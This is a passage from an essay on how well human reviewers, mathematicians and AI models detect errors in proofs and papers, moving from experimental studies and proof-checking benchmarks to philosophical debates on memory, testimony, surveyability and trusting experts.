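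The 95% also does not account for differences between reviewers. If reviewers were all alike, and catching one error made no difference to catching another, the number of errors each found would have a standard deviation of at most 1.4. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, reports 1.9 for the first paper. So some reviewers found many errors while others found hardly any, and an editor with one favourable report can't tell which sort of reviewer wrote it.

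Training reviewers doesn't help much. Schroter and colleagues gave two of their three groups short training, which had only a slight effect. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. Telling reviewers exactly what to check may help more. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 people who had never reviewed a clinical trial each judged one real manuscript on nine points, such as whether the authors had switched the main outcome. With an online checklist tool and a training module, they got an average of 6.39 of nine right. The journals' usual reviewers averaged 5.03, and random guessing would average 4.5.

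The flaws in that study were real omissions rather than planted errors, which could be unusually hard or easy to spot. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites another study of real trials, in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies. So reviewers seem to do no better at finding real flaws than planted ones, at least when the flaws are omissions.

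### Mathematicians reading short proofs

Errors in proofs should be more clear-cut than weaknesses in clinical trials, because a step in a proof is supposed to be either correct or flawed. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) showed six short proofs to 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year students and recorded their eye movements. Three of the proofs had clear mistakes. One was supposed to show that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. It relied on the false claim that every number with this remainder has a prime factor with the same remainder. For example, 9 leaves a remainder of 1, but its only prime factor is 3.

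All 12 mathematicians rejected all three flawed proofs. If we treat their 36 verdicts as independent, this is compatible with a true detection probability as low as 92%, but not much lower. The students rejected the flawed proofs 26 times out of 54, or 48%. They also rejected a proof that earlier researchers had classified as valid 7 times out of 18, or 39%. Because these rates are so close, a student's approval of a proof that is equally likely to be valid or flawed raises the probability that it is valid from 50% to just 54%.

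The mathematicians disagreed about the other three proofs. They split 7 to 5 in favour of one, 7 to 5 against another and 6 to 6 on the last. Some of the objections were about style. Others were about how much an author may leave out, and one mathematician said the last proof was probably valid but had a lot of hidden assumptions.

Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, had already found the same problem with one of these proofs, which has five lines. It shows that if *n*² is a multiple of 3, then so is *n*, and it moves from "*n* × *n* = 3*x*" to "3 divides *n*" without giving a reason. The move is correct because a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. All eight mathematicians in the study knew this, but they couldn't decide whether a student could take it for granted. Five of them eventually rejected the proof, all with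 reservations. A detection probability makes sense only if people agree on what counts as a flaw, and these experts didn't agree even though they understood every line.

Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 mathematicians about a single calculus proof and again found substantial disagreement. They then showed those who had accepted the proof a reason others had given for rejecting it, and most did not change their minds. Wentworth worries that people may fail to recognise a flaw even when someone points it out, and that could explain this result, but different standards are at least as likely an explanation, because a mathematician can agree that a justification is missing and still think the proof doesn't need it. The disagreement also depends on the kind of argument. Weber and Czocher (2019),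 in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual one and a computer-assisted one but largely agreed about ordinary proofs.

Weber also recorded what his mathematicians did at each line, by asking them to think aloud. They judged 225 assertions between them:

| What the mathematician did | Assertions |
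|---|---|
| Accepted it at once, without comment | 122 |
| Accepted it after an informal argument from the properties of the objects | 33 |
| Accepted it after trying examples | 19 |
| Accepted it after constructing a small proof | 15 |
| Accepted it for some other reason | 10 |
| Rejected it | 20 |
| Could not decide | 6 |

Even when a proof is only a few lines long, experts fully check only a small share of its steps. One expert accepted a general claim about powers of 3 after trying one case, 3² + 1 = 10. Another tested a claim with the number 8, although the proof was about numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

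Checking a claim with examples is less careless than it sounds, because it can have a high chance of exposing an error. Anyone who tested the false claim about primes on small numbers would find that it holds for 5 but fails for 9. The method fails when a claim is false only in larger cases, or when the reader happens to pick examples that fit.

### Other people's arguments and one's own

People who produce an argument usually check it before handing it over, and there is some evidence that they check it badly. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016), participants solved a series of short reasoning problems and wrote an argument for each answer. They then evaluated arguments that other people had supposedly given for different answers. In one trial, the researchers secretly swapped the labels, so that the participant's own argument appeared as someone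 else's.

Some participants noticed that an argument presented as someone else's was their own. Among those who didn't, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected the argument, which they had written a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it if the answer was wrong, so they weren't simply being hostile to strangers. They were better at telling good arguments from bad ones when they thought the arguments weren't theirs. The people who didn't recognize their own argument may have been less attentive than the rest, so the percentages may not apply to everyone.

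AI models do something similar. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, asked models to write proofs in a very simple formal language that a program could check. The proofs often contained a logical error that the same model would reject if shown that inference on its own. This may be because a model shown a single inference is asked whether it follows, whereas a model writing a proof is working towards the conclusion. That explanation is more plausible for a language model than pride of authorship.

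A producer's assurance that its argument is correct gives a checker only weak evidence. The producer may still be a useful reviewer if it sees the steps separately, or sees them as someone else's.

### How well AI models check proofs

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, collected 888 proofs that AI models had written for problems at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level. The models made the errors while trying to write correct proofs; none were planted. Experts with doctoral-level training read each proof in full, decided whether it was valid, and marked the step where each invalid proof failed. Kong and colleagues then asked 11 models to judge the proofs.

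Four of the results are below. The last two columns apply Bayes' rule to a proof that starts at even odds of being valid.

| Model | Invalid proofs rejected (*d*) | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason | Valid proofs rejected (*f*) | Chance of validity if the model accepts | Chance of validity if it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 73% | 55% | 21% | 75% | 22% |
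| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71% | 56% | 22% | 73% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 39% | 6% | 65% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 35% | 4% | 61% | 9% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught almost twice as many invalid proofs as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but it also rejected about six times as many valid ones. GPT-5.5's approval of a proof is therefore stronger evidence than Claude's, but its rejection is weaker evidence.

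These figures probably understate how well models check ordinary proofs. Kong and colleagues first ran a smaller model over the candidate proofs several times and removed those that were trivial for it to judge, so the remaining proofs tend to be plausible. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since. But a checker most needs to catch flawed proofs that are plausible.

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. Students also reject flawed proofs for bad reasons. Weber describes an earlier study in which 13 undergraduates read a flawed proof in real analysis. Six rejected it, but only two had a legitimate mathematical reason. A bad reason does no harm if the checker needs only a yes or no, but it matters a great deal if somebody has to repair the proof or if a checker who understands only part of it wants to see the flaw for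 themselves.

Of the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 74 had errors of reasoning, such as an unjustified leap or a circular argument, and 25 had structural errors, such as ending before covering everything the argument needed to. Kong and colleagues infer that models have trouble with flaws that require looking at an argument as a whole. The false proof that 8,051 is prime would fit this, since every line is correct but the list of divisions is one too short. However, the counts include only the errors GPT-5.5 missed. Without knowing how many structural errors the 888 proofs contained, one can't say whether it missed them more often than other kinds.

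In 94 of 95 cases where GPT-5.5 rejected a valid proof, experts judged that it was too strict and had treated a conventional omission or a choice of notation as a real error. Human mathematicians split 7 to 5 over whether a similar issue was a real error.

Running a check several times can catch more errors. Kong and colleagues trained a smaller model to verify proofs, ran it eight times on each proof, and accepted only those that passed all eight. On 94 proofs kept out of the training, this rejected 85% of the invalid proofs, compared with 77% for a single run, and 21% of the valid ones, compared with 19%. If the runs had made their errors independently, they would have rejected over 99.99% of the invalid proofs and about four-fifths of the valid ones. So the runs mostly make the same judgements, right or wrong, and seven repetitions add much less than seven new readers might.

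Training made a larger difference. Before it, the small model rejected 52% of the invalid proofs in this set and 24% of the valid ones. With the training and the eight runs, it rejected 85% of the invalid proofs and 21% of the valid ones, better than GPT-5.5's 80% and 37%. The BMJ reviewers had a short course, while this model was trained on about 2,000 expert annotations and about 1,200 repaired proofs, so the contrast doesn't show that people can't be trained to find errors. The test proofs were new to the model, but it may have been trained on some of the same problems.

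All these rates depend on the experts' verdicts being correct, but experts make mistakes too. If an answer key is wrong 5% of the time, a perfect checker will appear to be wrong 5% of the time, and an imperfect one that makes the same mistakes as the experts can score higher. Some of the 94 rejections that the experts called too strict could be right. When a model and an expert disagree about a final number, somebody can redo the calculation, but it is harder to settle whether a proof left out something it needed.

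### Does skill at producing carry over to checking?

A system's *generation-verification gap* is the difference between how well it produces correct answers and how well it recognises them. People often assume that systems are better at checking answers than at producing them, and this is usually true for models that recall facts.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight models on sentences stating these facts and tested them during training. The models learned to confirm that Hoibalbali was the cure before they could name it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to name the cure much faster than the ability to recognise it. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models were also better at recognising correct share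 prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers than at stating them, though this gap closed for facts that many web pages mention.

A fair comparison has to allow for guessing. A model that knows nothing will be right half the time on yes-or-no questions if half the answers are "yes", but will almost never guess the name of an invented cure. If 90% of the statements it sees are true, it can score 90% by agreeing with everything. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score that a checker would get by always giving the more common answer:

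$$U_V' = U_V - \max(\alpha,\, 1-\alpha)$$

Here *U*<sub>V</sub> is the share of statements that the model judges correctly and α is the share that are false.

They also found a failure that may not show up in this score. After they trained the models on a new version of a fact, the models gave the new answer when asked, but confirmed both the new and old versions as correct. A checker like that has a detection probability close to zero for an argument that relies on an outdated fact.

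Davidson and colleagues distinguish this factual gap from two others. In a computational gap, the task is to solve a problem rather than remember something. In an aesthetic gap, a reader might recognise good prose without being able to write it. A large gap of one kind is not evidence of a gap of another kind. Recognising a name is an easy and well-studied memory task, and there is no reason to expect finding a hole in a proof to resemble it.

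The results for proofs show little sign that models are better at checking than at writing. GPT-5.5 scored about 52 when judging the 888 proofs, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect checker scores 100. When Kong and colleagues asked it to write proofs, it succeeded on 64.5% of the undergraduate problems and 48.9% of the doctoral ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 34 at checking and proved 59% of the undergraduate problems and 40% of the doctoral ones. The comparison is rough, because the two tests used different selections of problems, both chosen for difficulty. *QEDBench* (2026), another set of tests with university-level proofs, starts from a similar complaint, that the usual method of having one model grade another's work agrees poorly with experts.

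Kong and colleagues tested whether the models that write the best proofs are also the best at checking them. They ranked 11 models on each skill, using 31 doctoral-level problems. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

| Skill at writing proofs compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Overall score for checking | 0.214 |
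| Share of invalid proofs rejected for the right reason | 0.784 |
| Share of valid proofs accepted | −0.492 |

With only 11 models, a correlation must be above roughly 0.6 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Only the correlation of 0.784 is that high, and the correlation of 0.214 is compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one.

Kong and colleagues suggest that finding critical errors is closely related to being able to construct a rigorous proof. That is plausible, but part of the correlation may come from strictness, since a checker can detect more errors simply by objecting more often. GPT-5.5, the best producer of proofs on these problems, correctly rejected 64% of the invalid proofs but also rejected 47% of the valid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly rejected 47% of the invalid proofs but rejected fewer than 4% of the valid ones. So a good producer's approval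 deserves more weight than a weak producer's, but its objections may deserve less.

### From ten lines to a hundred pages

The readers in most of these experiments knew they had to judge whether something was wrong. Someone else had already identified the flaws, or thought they had, and the argument was short enough to finish in one sitting.

Length alone wouldn't make a reader less likely to catch a single flawed step. A mathematician who catches 95% of flawed steps, and who reads all 2,000 steps of a long proof with the same care, still has a 95% chance of catching the one that is wrong. But readers can't stay that careful indefinitely, as the referees of Hales's proof found, and some flaws aren't visible in any single step. Inglis and Alcock note that the proofs in their earlier study may have been too simple to prompt the more complicated strategies mathematicians say they use, such as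 skimming for structure first. *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018), a later study of how people read whole research papers, again found no sign of such skimming, but it didn't examine what readers miss.

Experimenters can plant only errors they understand, and can count only errors that somebody has recognised. Studies of planted errors therefore leave out the kind that survive in published work, which a competent author has already missed. There are no experiments on these errors, but there are some well-documented cases.

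In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. It was accepted for 11 years. The proof colours a map one region at a time. In the hard case, the last region has five neighbours, coloured red, blue, red, yellow and green in order around it, and Kempe has to recolour both red neighbours so that the last region can be red. He swaps red and green throughout a connected part of the map starting from one red neighbour, then does the same with red and yellow starting from the other. He shows that each swap is safe, because a chain of regions in other colours stops it from spreading to the wrong neighbour. But he shows this only for the original colouring, and the first swap can break the chain that made the second one safe.

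A reader who checked each colour swap separately in Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem would find nothing wrong. William Story, an editor of the journal that published it, read the proof closely enough to repair other details in a note in the same issue. Percy Heawood found the flaw, and in 1890 he published a map on which the method fails. If 20 competent readers had each had an independent 30% chance of catching the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it would have been less than one in a thousand. So either very few people had read the proof to check it, or readers were missing the same thing. The theorem is true, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with the help of a computer.

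In *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014), Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, described errors in his own work. One was in a paper from the early 1990s that became a foundation for much of his later research. Several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used its results. Around 2000, Voevodsky was lecturing on the subject while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. During this work, Voevodsky discovered that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. A weaker version was enough for all the applications.

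Voevodsky thought this happened because people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from an author they trust and looks like other arguments they know to be correct. The seminar groups were probably reading to learn the method, and people who read for that purpose start by assuming the proof works. The participants in the experiments did not assume this, which is a good reason to think their detection rates are higher than ordinary readers'.

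Cases like these can't show how often readers find errors, because they leave out both the errors nobody has found and the great majority of proofs, which have held up. They do show how long experts can miss a flaw despite having every opportunity to see it.

The other error Voevodsky described lasted longer. In 1991 he and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem about higher-dimensional generalisations of groups. In 1998 Carlos Simpson released an argument that the theorem could not be true, but he couldn't say which step of their proof was wrong. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Other mathematicians therefore had two contradictory arguments and knew of no flaw in either. Voevodsky kept believing he was right until the autumn of 2013.

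## When is it reasonable to believe an argument one has checked only in part?

From 1998 to 2013, anyone who wanted to use Voevodsky and Kapranov's theorem had one argument for it, another against it, and no known flaw in either. Probably few of these readers had checked both in full. What they should have believed depended partly on how likely each check was to expose an error, and partly on whose checks they could rely on: their own from the week before, a colleague's, a referee's, or a stranger's.

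### One reader and a long proof

René Descartes considered a reader who can follow every step of a proof but can't hold them all in mind at once. In *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, which he probably wrote in the 1620s and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Method*, never completed, he allowed two routes to certainty. Intuition is grasping a simple truth at once, such as that a triangle has three sides. Deduction is going through a chain of such truths one at a time. By the end of a long chain, the reader no longer sees the beginning and can only remember having seen it, so deduction, Descartes wrote, "in a sense gets its certainty from memory".

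Suppose someone has worked out how A compares in size with B, B with C, C with D, and D with E, but doesn't yet see how A compares with E. Descartes advises going through the four comparisons repeatedly, until the mind passes from the first to the last so quickly that it relies on memory for almost nothing.

This advice works well against forgetting but much less well against misunderstanding. A reader who misjudges the step from C to D will probably misjudge it again on the fifth pass. The method also limits how long a proof can be. Gaukroger, in *Descartes' Conception of Inference*, describes Ian Hacking's strong reading of the passage, on which deduction has no real role in knowledge. If that were right, nobody could know a theorem whose proof was too long to take in at a glance.

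Descartes demanded certainty, which most people who rely on an argument can do without, so his advice offers little to someone who can check only part of one. He told readers who reached something they couldn't grasp well enough to stop there and leave what followed alone. He also didn't think they could rely on other people's judgement. On a difficult question, he thought, a few people are more likely to have found the truth than many. He held that someone who memorised every known proof but couldn't solve problems would have learned history rather than science, a standard by which hardly anyone today knows much mathematics.

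In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that we can't be certain of a proof because people make mistakes in applying the infallible rules of mathematics. Anyone who finishes a proof should therefore consider how often their reasoning has gone wrong before and lower their confidence to match. He observed that a mathematician's confidence in a new proof grows each time they go over it, rises further when friends approve, and is greatest when the whole learned world agrees. Merchants, he added, don't rely on an accountant's skill alone, but also structure their accounts to guard against mistakes.

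Hume went on to argue that an estimate of one's own reliability is also a judgement, so it may be wrong and calls for another reduction in confidence. The same is true of that correction, and so on without end. He concluded that the rules of logic, followed strictly, would reduce every belief to nothing.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the arithmetic. An endless series of reductions can have a small total effect. For example, the product 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 × …, with one more 9 in each factor, never falls below 0.89. A further doubt also doesn't have to lower the estimate at all. Someone who puts their reliability at 90% and then admits that it could just as easily be 85% or 95% still has a 90% chance of being right.

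Hume didn't expect anyone to live by the conclusion either. He wrote that nobody had ever sincerely held it, because people can no more stop judging than stop breathing, and after one or two corrections the reasoning becomes too strained to affect belief. De Pierris, in *Hume and Descartes on Skepticism with Regard to Demonstrative Reasoning*, thinks commentators have paid too much attention to the endless reduction and too little to the earlier argument about deductive reasoning itself. The earlier argument is also the one that matters for someone who checks only part of a proof. If one in ten of the proofs that once seemed perfect to a reader turned out to be wrong, the reader should have about 90% confidence in the next one that seems perfect, however clear it looks.

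The philosopher Tyler Burge's *Content Preservation* (1993) sets certainty aside and argues that what one learns from a long deduction is still *a priori*, meaning that its justification comes from reasoning and not from the senses. Someone on line 40 of a proof can use line 3 directly, without first arguing that it is probably true because they remember proving it and their memory is usually good. Memory preserves the line along with whatever justified it. Burge calls the right to rely on memory in this way an *entitlement*, which people can have without being able to defend it or even understand it (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Tyler Burge*).

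Burge thought that testimony carries a claim from one mind to another much as memory carries it from one time to another, and that the hearer may accept the claim unless there is a reason not to. In 1993 he even held that a belief based on someone's word could be purely a priori.

Christensen and Kornblith (1997), in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, objected that hearing the words not only passes the claim along but also helps justify believing it. Suppose a diagram helps Ben see why Pythagoras's theorem is true, and he later learns that he hallucinated the diagram. His reasons for believing the theorem are as good as before. But if he believes there is a stop sign because Mary told him so, and then learns that he hallucinated the conversation, he no longer has any reason to believe it.

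Christensen and Kornblith also doubted that memory only preserves what was learned. In one of their examples, Sophie and Sam both remember that the Vikings reached America before Columbus but have forgotten how they learned it. Sophie remembers it because it fits what she learned on an excellent history course, while Sam remembers it because it fits a crank's book that credits the Vikings with inventing the light bulb. Christensen and Kornblith judged that only Sophie's belief is justified.

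Burge later called his claim about purely a priori testimony a large mistake, though not for the reasons his critics had given. He still held that people have a basic entitlement to rely on what others tell them. The claim about memory also has defenders, and *Memory, anaphora, and content preservation* proposes a mechanism by which memory could preserve content as Burge described.

For someone who has checked only part of an argument, whether the justification counts as a priori matters less than the fact that preserving a justification doesn't improve it. Frise, who writes on the epistemology of memory, states one version of the view as the claim that a remembered belief keeps its status, whether positive or negative. If a reader skimmed a step on Monday, remembering it on Friday doesn't make the check any more thorough, although by then the step may feel established. Burge gives a good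 account of why readers don't have to redo their earlier checks, but how strong those checks were is a separate question.

### Relying on other people

Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. His main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, on the production of short-lived "charmed" particles. Building the equipment and collecting the data each took about 50 person-years. Five groups then went through more than two million photographs to isolate 47 events. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Even someone who lived long enough to do all the work alone would have had no reason to, because the result would have been out of date long before they finished.

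In Hardwig's simplified version of the situation, Alice knows one fact and Bob knows another. Carol takes Alice's word for the first fact and infers a result from it. Dan takes Carol's word for her result and Bob's word for the second fact, and draws a conclusion from the two. Does anybody know the conclusion if nobody has checked everything it rests on?

Hardwig thought it absurd to deny that such research produces knowledge, so he saw two options and left the reader to choose between them. Either Dan knows the conclusion "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the group knows it but no single member does.

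In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig added that this dependence is partly a matter of character. Dan needs Carol to be competent, but also to be honest, to have worked carefully, and to know the limits of her competence. He usually can't check any of this by looking at her result. Hardwig concluded that trust is often more basic than data or logical argument, because without it most data and arguments would be unavailable.

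Michel Blais had already replied to the 1985 paper that self-interest could largely take the place of trust, because researchers who cheat lose the cooperation of their colleagues. Leefmann and Lesle (2018), in *Knowledge from Scientific Expert Testimony Without Epistemic Trust*, also reject the idea that knowledge from experts has to rest on trust. Incentives give Dan a reason to believe Carol that doesn't depend on her good character. But they work only if someone is likely to catch a cheat, and they do little about honest mistakes, which Carol doesn't know she is making.

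Hardwig held that a layperson can raise an objection, but experts have to decide whether it is sound, and the layperson may have to accept their rejection of it even if the objection still seems good to them. He made an exception for evidence that an expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Such evidence matters more to a layperson than to another expert, who can test the argument directly.

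This rule is too strict for many partial checkers. One of the flawed proofs in Inglis and Alcock's study relied on a claim about prime factors that fails for the number 9. A schoolchild who notices this doesn't have to wait for a number theorist's ruling, because anyone can check the counterexample. A number theorist is still the right person to ask whether another proof could replace the flawed one.

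### The enormous theorem

The classification of the finite simple groups is a good test of the idea that a group of people can know what none of its members knows. The theorem states that every finite simple group either belongs to one of three kinds of infinite family or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The enormous proof has to rule out any other finite simple group.

In *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, Habgood-Coote and Tanswell draw on a history by Alma Steingart to examine how more than 100 mathematicians produced the proof. Nobody has read all of it. Daniel Gorenstein, who came closest to managing the project, admitted in his review of one of the papers that he hadn't read it in complete detail, and later said that the referee couldn't follow it either. Another reviewer wrote much the same about a 260-page paper that Gorenstein co-wrote.

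Gorenstein declared the proof of the classification of finite simple groups complete as of February 1981, but the part about "quasithin" groups rested on a faulty sketch. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a replacement of about 1,000 pages in 2004.

Specialists knew that the papers contained many errors, but they defended the proof by saying that the errors were "local", meaning that experts could repair them with known methods without changing the result. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell call a proof with only such errors *fixable*. They point out that whether a proof is fixable depends on who is available to fix it, and that nobody has drawn a clear line between local and serious errors. A sceptic could say that "local" is just a reassuring word for uncorrected errors.

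The specialists also argued that with so many people working on the subject from so many directions, somebody would have noticed a serious error or a missing group. People often reason this way. For example, someone who hasn't heard that the United States is at war with China can safely conclude that it isn't. According to the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, for such reasoning to give knowledge, there must be a source that would report the news, is reliable about it and has had enough time to find it, and the news would have to reach the person relying on not having heard it.

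The lack of reported problems is stronger evidence against some problems than others. Anyone who discovered a new sporadic group would have published it, while someone who found an error would normally have written to the author, so outsiders might never have heard. But people can only report a missing group if they can find it. A colleague once asked John Thompson, one of the main contributors to the proof, to imagine that St Peter wouldn't let him into heaven until he had found a missing group. Thompson replied that he would have no chance. If he was right, the lack of reports is weaker evidence that no group is missing than it first appears.

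The quasithin gap shows that this reasoning can lead people to accept an incomplete proof of a true theorem. In the early 1980s the specialists wrongly thought the proof was complete. The theorem was still correct, and Aschbacher and Smith found no new simple group when they filled the gap.

Habgood-Coote and Tanswell distinguish between knowing that the theorem is true and knowing its proof. An outsider can know that the theorem is true by relying on group theorists, just as readers of a scientific journal can know that the Higgs boson exists. Knowing the proof means understanding it and being able to carry it out. They argue that, for this theorem, only the community can do that. Each specialist knows a part, and a few people know how the parts fit together.

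Knowledge of this kind can disappear. Some results existed only as common knowledge among specialists. Smith, whose generation has been trying to write the ideas down in time, said in 2015, "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget." A second version of the proof, begun by the early 1980s, is meant to correct the errors and record what is missing. Its authors expect it to fill eleven volumes.

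Kevin Buzzard has cited the classification as a result open to doubt, because the available proof relies on papers that cite other papers that never appeared. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, he says it is fine for a paper to have 20 authors when "each author understands their bit", but he objects that for some parts of the classification there may be nobody who understands them and nothing to read. That distinction seems right. A reader can reasonably rely on a proof that many people have checked in parts, provided that somebody has checked each part and each connection, and that others can still find out what they checked.

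### Does somebody have to see the whole proof?

Habgood-Coote and Tanswell argue that if the classification counts as proved, philosophers have to give up or revise some popular conditions on what a proof is. The best known is *surveyability*, which Thomas Tymoczko introduced into the modern debate in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). He described a proof as something "that can be looked over, reviewed, verified by a rational agent".

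Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem relied on a computer to check well over a thousand arrangements of regions, and no mathematician could go through all that work by hand. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem has changed the idea of proof, because the evidence now includes a kind of experiment in which someone runs a machine and observes the result. He did not conclude that people should doubt the theorem.

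To show what is strange about this, Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius called Simon. Simon proves many theorems in the ordinary way, then starts announcing results without proofs. His colleagues have never known him to be wrong, so they begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in their arguments. Tymoczko thought that "the computer says" has the same form.

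Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people find out whether they have a proof, not part of what makes something a proof. On this view, computers gave mathematicians a new way to check proofs but didn't change the concept of proof. Edward Swart added that people who work through hundreds of similar cases by hand get bored and make mistakes, so a computer is often more reliable.

Both replies are convincing, but the Simon story still shows why a reader should want a computer's work to be checked independently. Simon's colleagues can only count his past successes, whereas other people can read a computer program, rewrite it and run it on different hardware. They did this with the four-colour theorem, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a version of the proof that a proof assistant had checked in full. The more such checks people carry out, the less a reader has to trust the computer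 in the way Simon's colleagues trust him.

Surveyability is also a looser requirement than it sounds. Tymoczko accepted Walter Feit and Thompson's 255-page proof of one part of the classification as surveyable. O. Bradley Bassler later distinguished *local* surveyability, being able to go through each step in some order, from *global* surveyability, seeing how the whole proof fits together. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell suggest that a community can have both if different people survey different parts and some of them understand how the parts connect. On this view the classification can count as a proof, though they add that whether anyone has actually done all this surveying is a question of fact.

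In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because of what their colleagues have done with it, not because they could derive it from axioms. Those colleagues have read the proof, explained it to one another, simplified it, and used the result in other work where a mistake would have caused trouble. Publication is only the start of this process, and most theorems never get much further.

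In one reported case, two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, published contradictory results. Each group studied the other's proof, and neither could find a mistake. Then a third group produced a proof that agreed with the Americans, and opinion turned against the Japanese result even though nobody had found the flaw in it.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were arguing against the plan to prove computer programs correct. They thought such proofs were so long and tedious that nobody would read them for pleasure or discuss them with a friend, so people could only accept them on faith or not at all. They underestimated machine checking. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis a day after its release, when it had been through hardly any of the social process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described, and anyone who doubted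 the certification could run the check again. Their argument holds up better for program specifications. A proof checker cannot detect whether a specification leaves out something that users care about, and such omissions usually come to light when people use the program and complain.

### Must readers be able to check for themselves?

Computers can also provide strong evidence for a theorem without proving it. A test for primes that Michael Rabin published in 1980 picks a smaller number at random and does a short calculation with it. A prime always passes, but an odd number that isn't prime fails for at least three-quarters of the possible picks, so it passes ten independent tests with probability at most 1/4¹⁰, or about one in a million.

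Mathematicians don't accept ten passes of a probabilistic test as proof that a number is prime. The test's chance of error, about one in a million, can't justify this, because they accept long written proofs that are far more likely to contain a mistake. In *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997), Don Fallis considered several other possible reasons and found none that justified treating the two kinds of evidence differently.

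In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, Kenny Easwaran (2009) calls a proof *transferable* if a relevant expert becomes convinced just by considering each of its steps, without taking the author's word for anything. Ordinary proofs have this property, but a report of ten random tests does not.

For example, suppose an author claims that 2,047 is prime and lists ten numbers that passed Rabin's test, namely 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on up to 1,024. A reader who repeats the calculations will find that all ten pass, but 2,047 is not prime, because it equals 23 × 89. Ten numbers picked at random would all pass less than once in a billion attempts, but this author picked numbers that were certain to pass. The author could also have made the list less suspicious, since 242 numbers pass. The calculations don't show how the author chose the numbers, so the reader has to trust the author's account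 of that.

Jeffrey Jackson replied in the same year that on any suitable definition, randomised arguments are transferable after all. To reduce the need for trust, the author could take the picks from a public lottery held after the number is announced, or readers could repeat the test with ten numbers of their own, which for 2,047 would take a computer almost no time. Fallis answered in 2011 that Easwaran was right to look at what mathematicians need as a community, but that this didn't justify rejecting probabilistic proofs altogether.

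Fallis seems to be right about that, since most mathematicians use the classification even though it isn't transferable to any individual. Partial checkers should still value the transferability Easwaran identified, even though they can't use it directly. An argument that doesn't transfer to someone who can't follow geometry may still transfer to geometers. Any geometer can then check it without the author's help, including one who wants to find a mistake. A layperson gains more from the approval of such critics than from the approval of people who had to rely on the author.

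Easwaran (2015) later described a related property, *convertibility*. A proof is convertible if someone who found a counterexample to the theorem could follow it through the proof to the step that fails. Simpson couldn't do this with Voevodsky and Kapranov's proof. Convertibility helps someone who can test the conclusion on examples but can't follow the reasoning, since experts can then use a failed example to find the error.

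### Choosing whom to believe

Someone who can follow none of the argument has to judge the people who can. Hardwig recognised that laypeople can spot only the more obvious frauds, and otherwise have to ask one expert about another. Alvin Goldman looked more closely at what they have to go on. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), he considered a novice who hears two experts disagree, and listed five sources of evidence:

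1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. whether other experts agree with one side
3. what people who can assess expertise think of them, including through degrees and other credentials
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

A novice usually can't judge the experts' arguments, but may be able to judge how the experts handle them. If one expert answers every objection while the other keeps ignoring them, this is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman was wary of judging by how quick and smooth the answers are, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can seem better informed than they are.

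Nor can the novice simply count experts. Suppose a guru has a hundred followers who believe whatever the guru believes. Hearing that they all agree adds nothing, because they would have agreed whether the guru was right or wrong. In general, if expert X already believes a claim, then Y's agreement is further evidence only if

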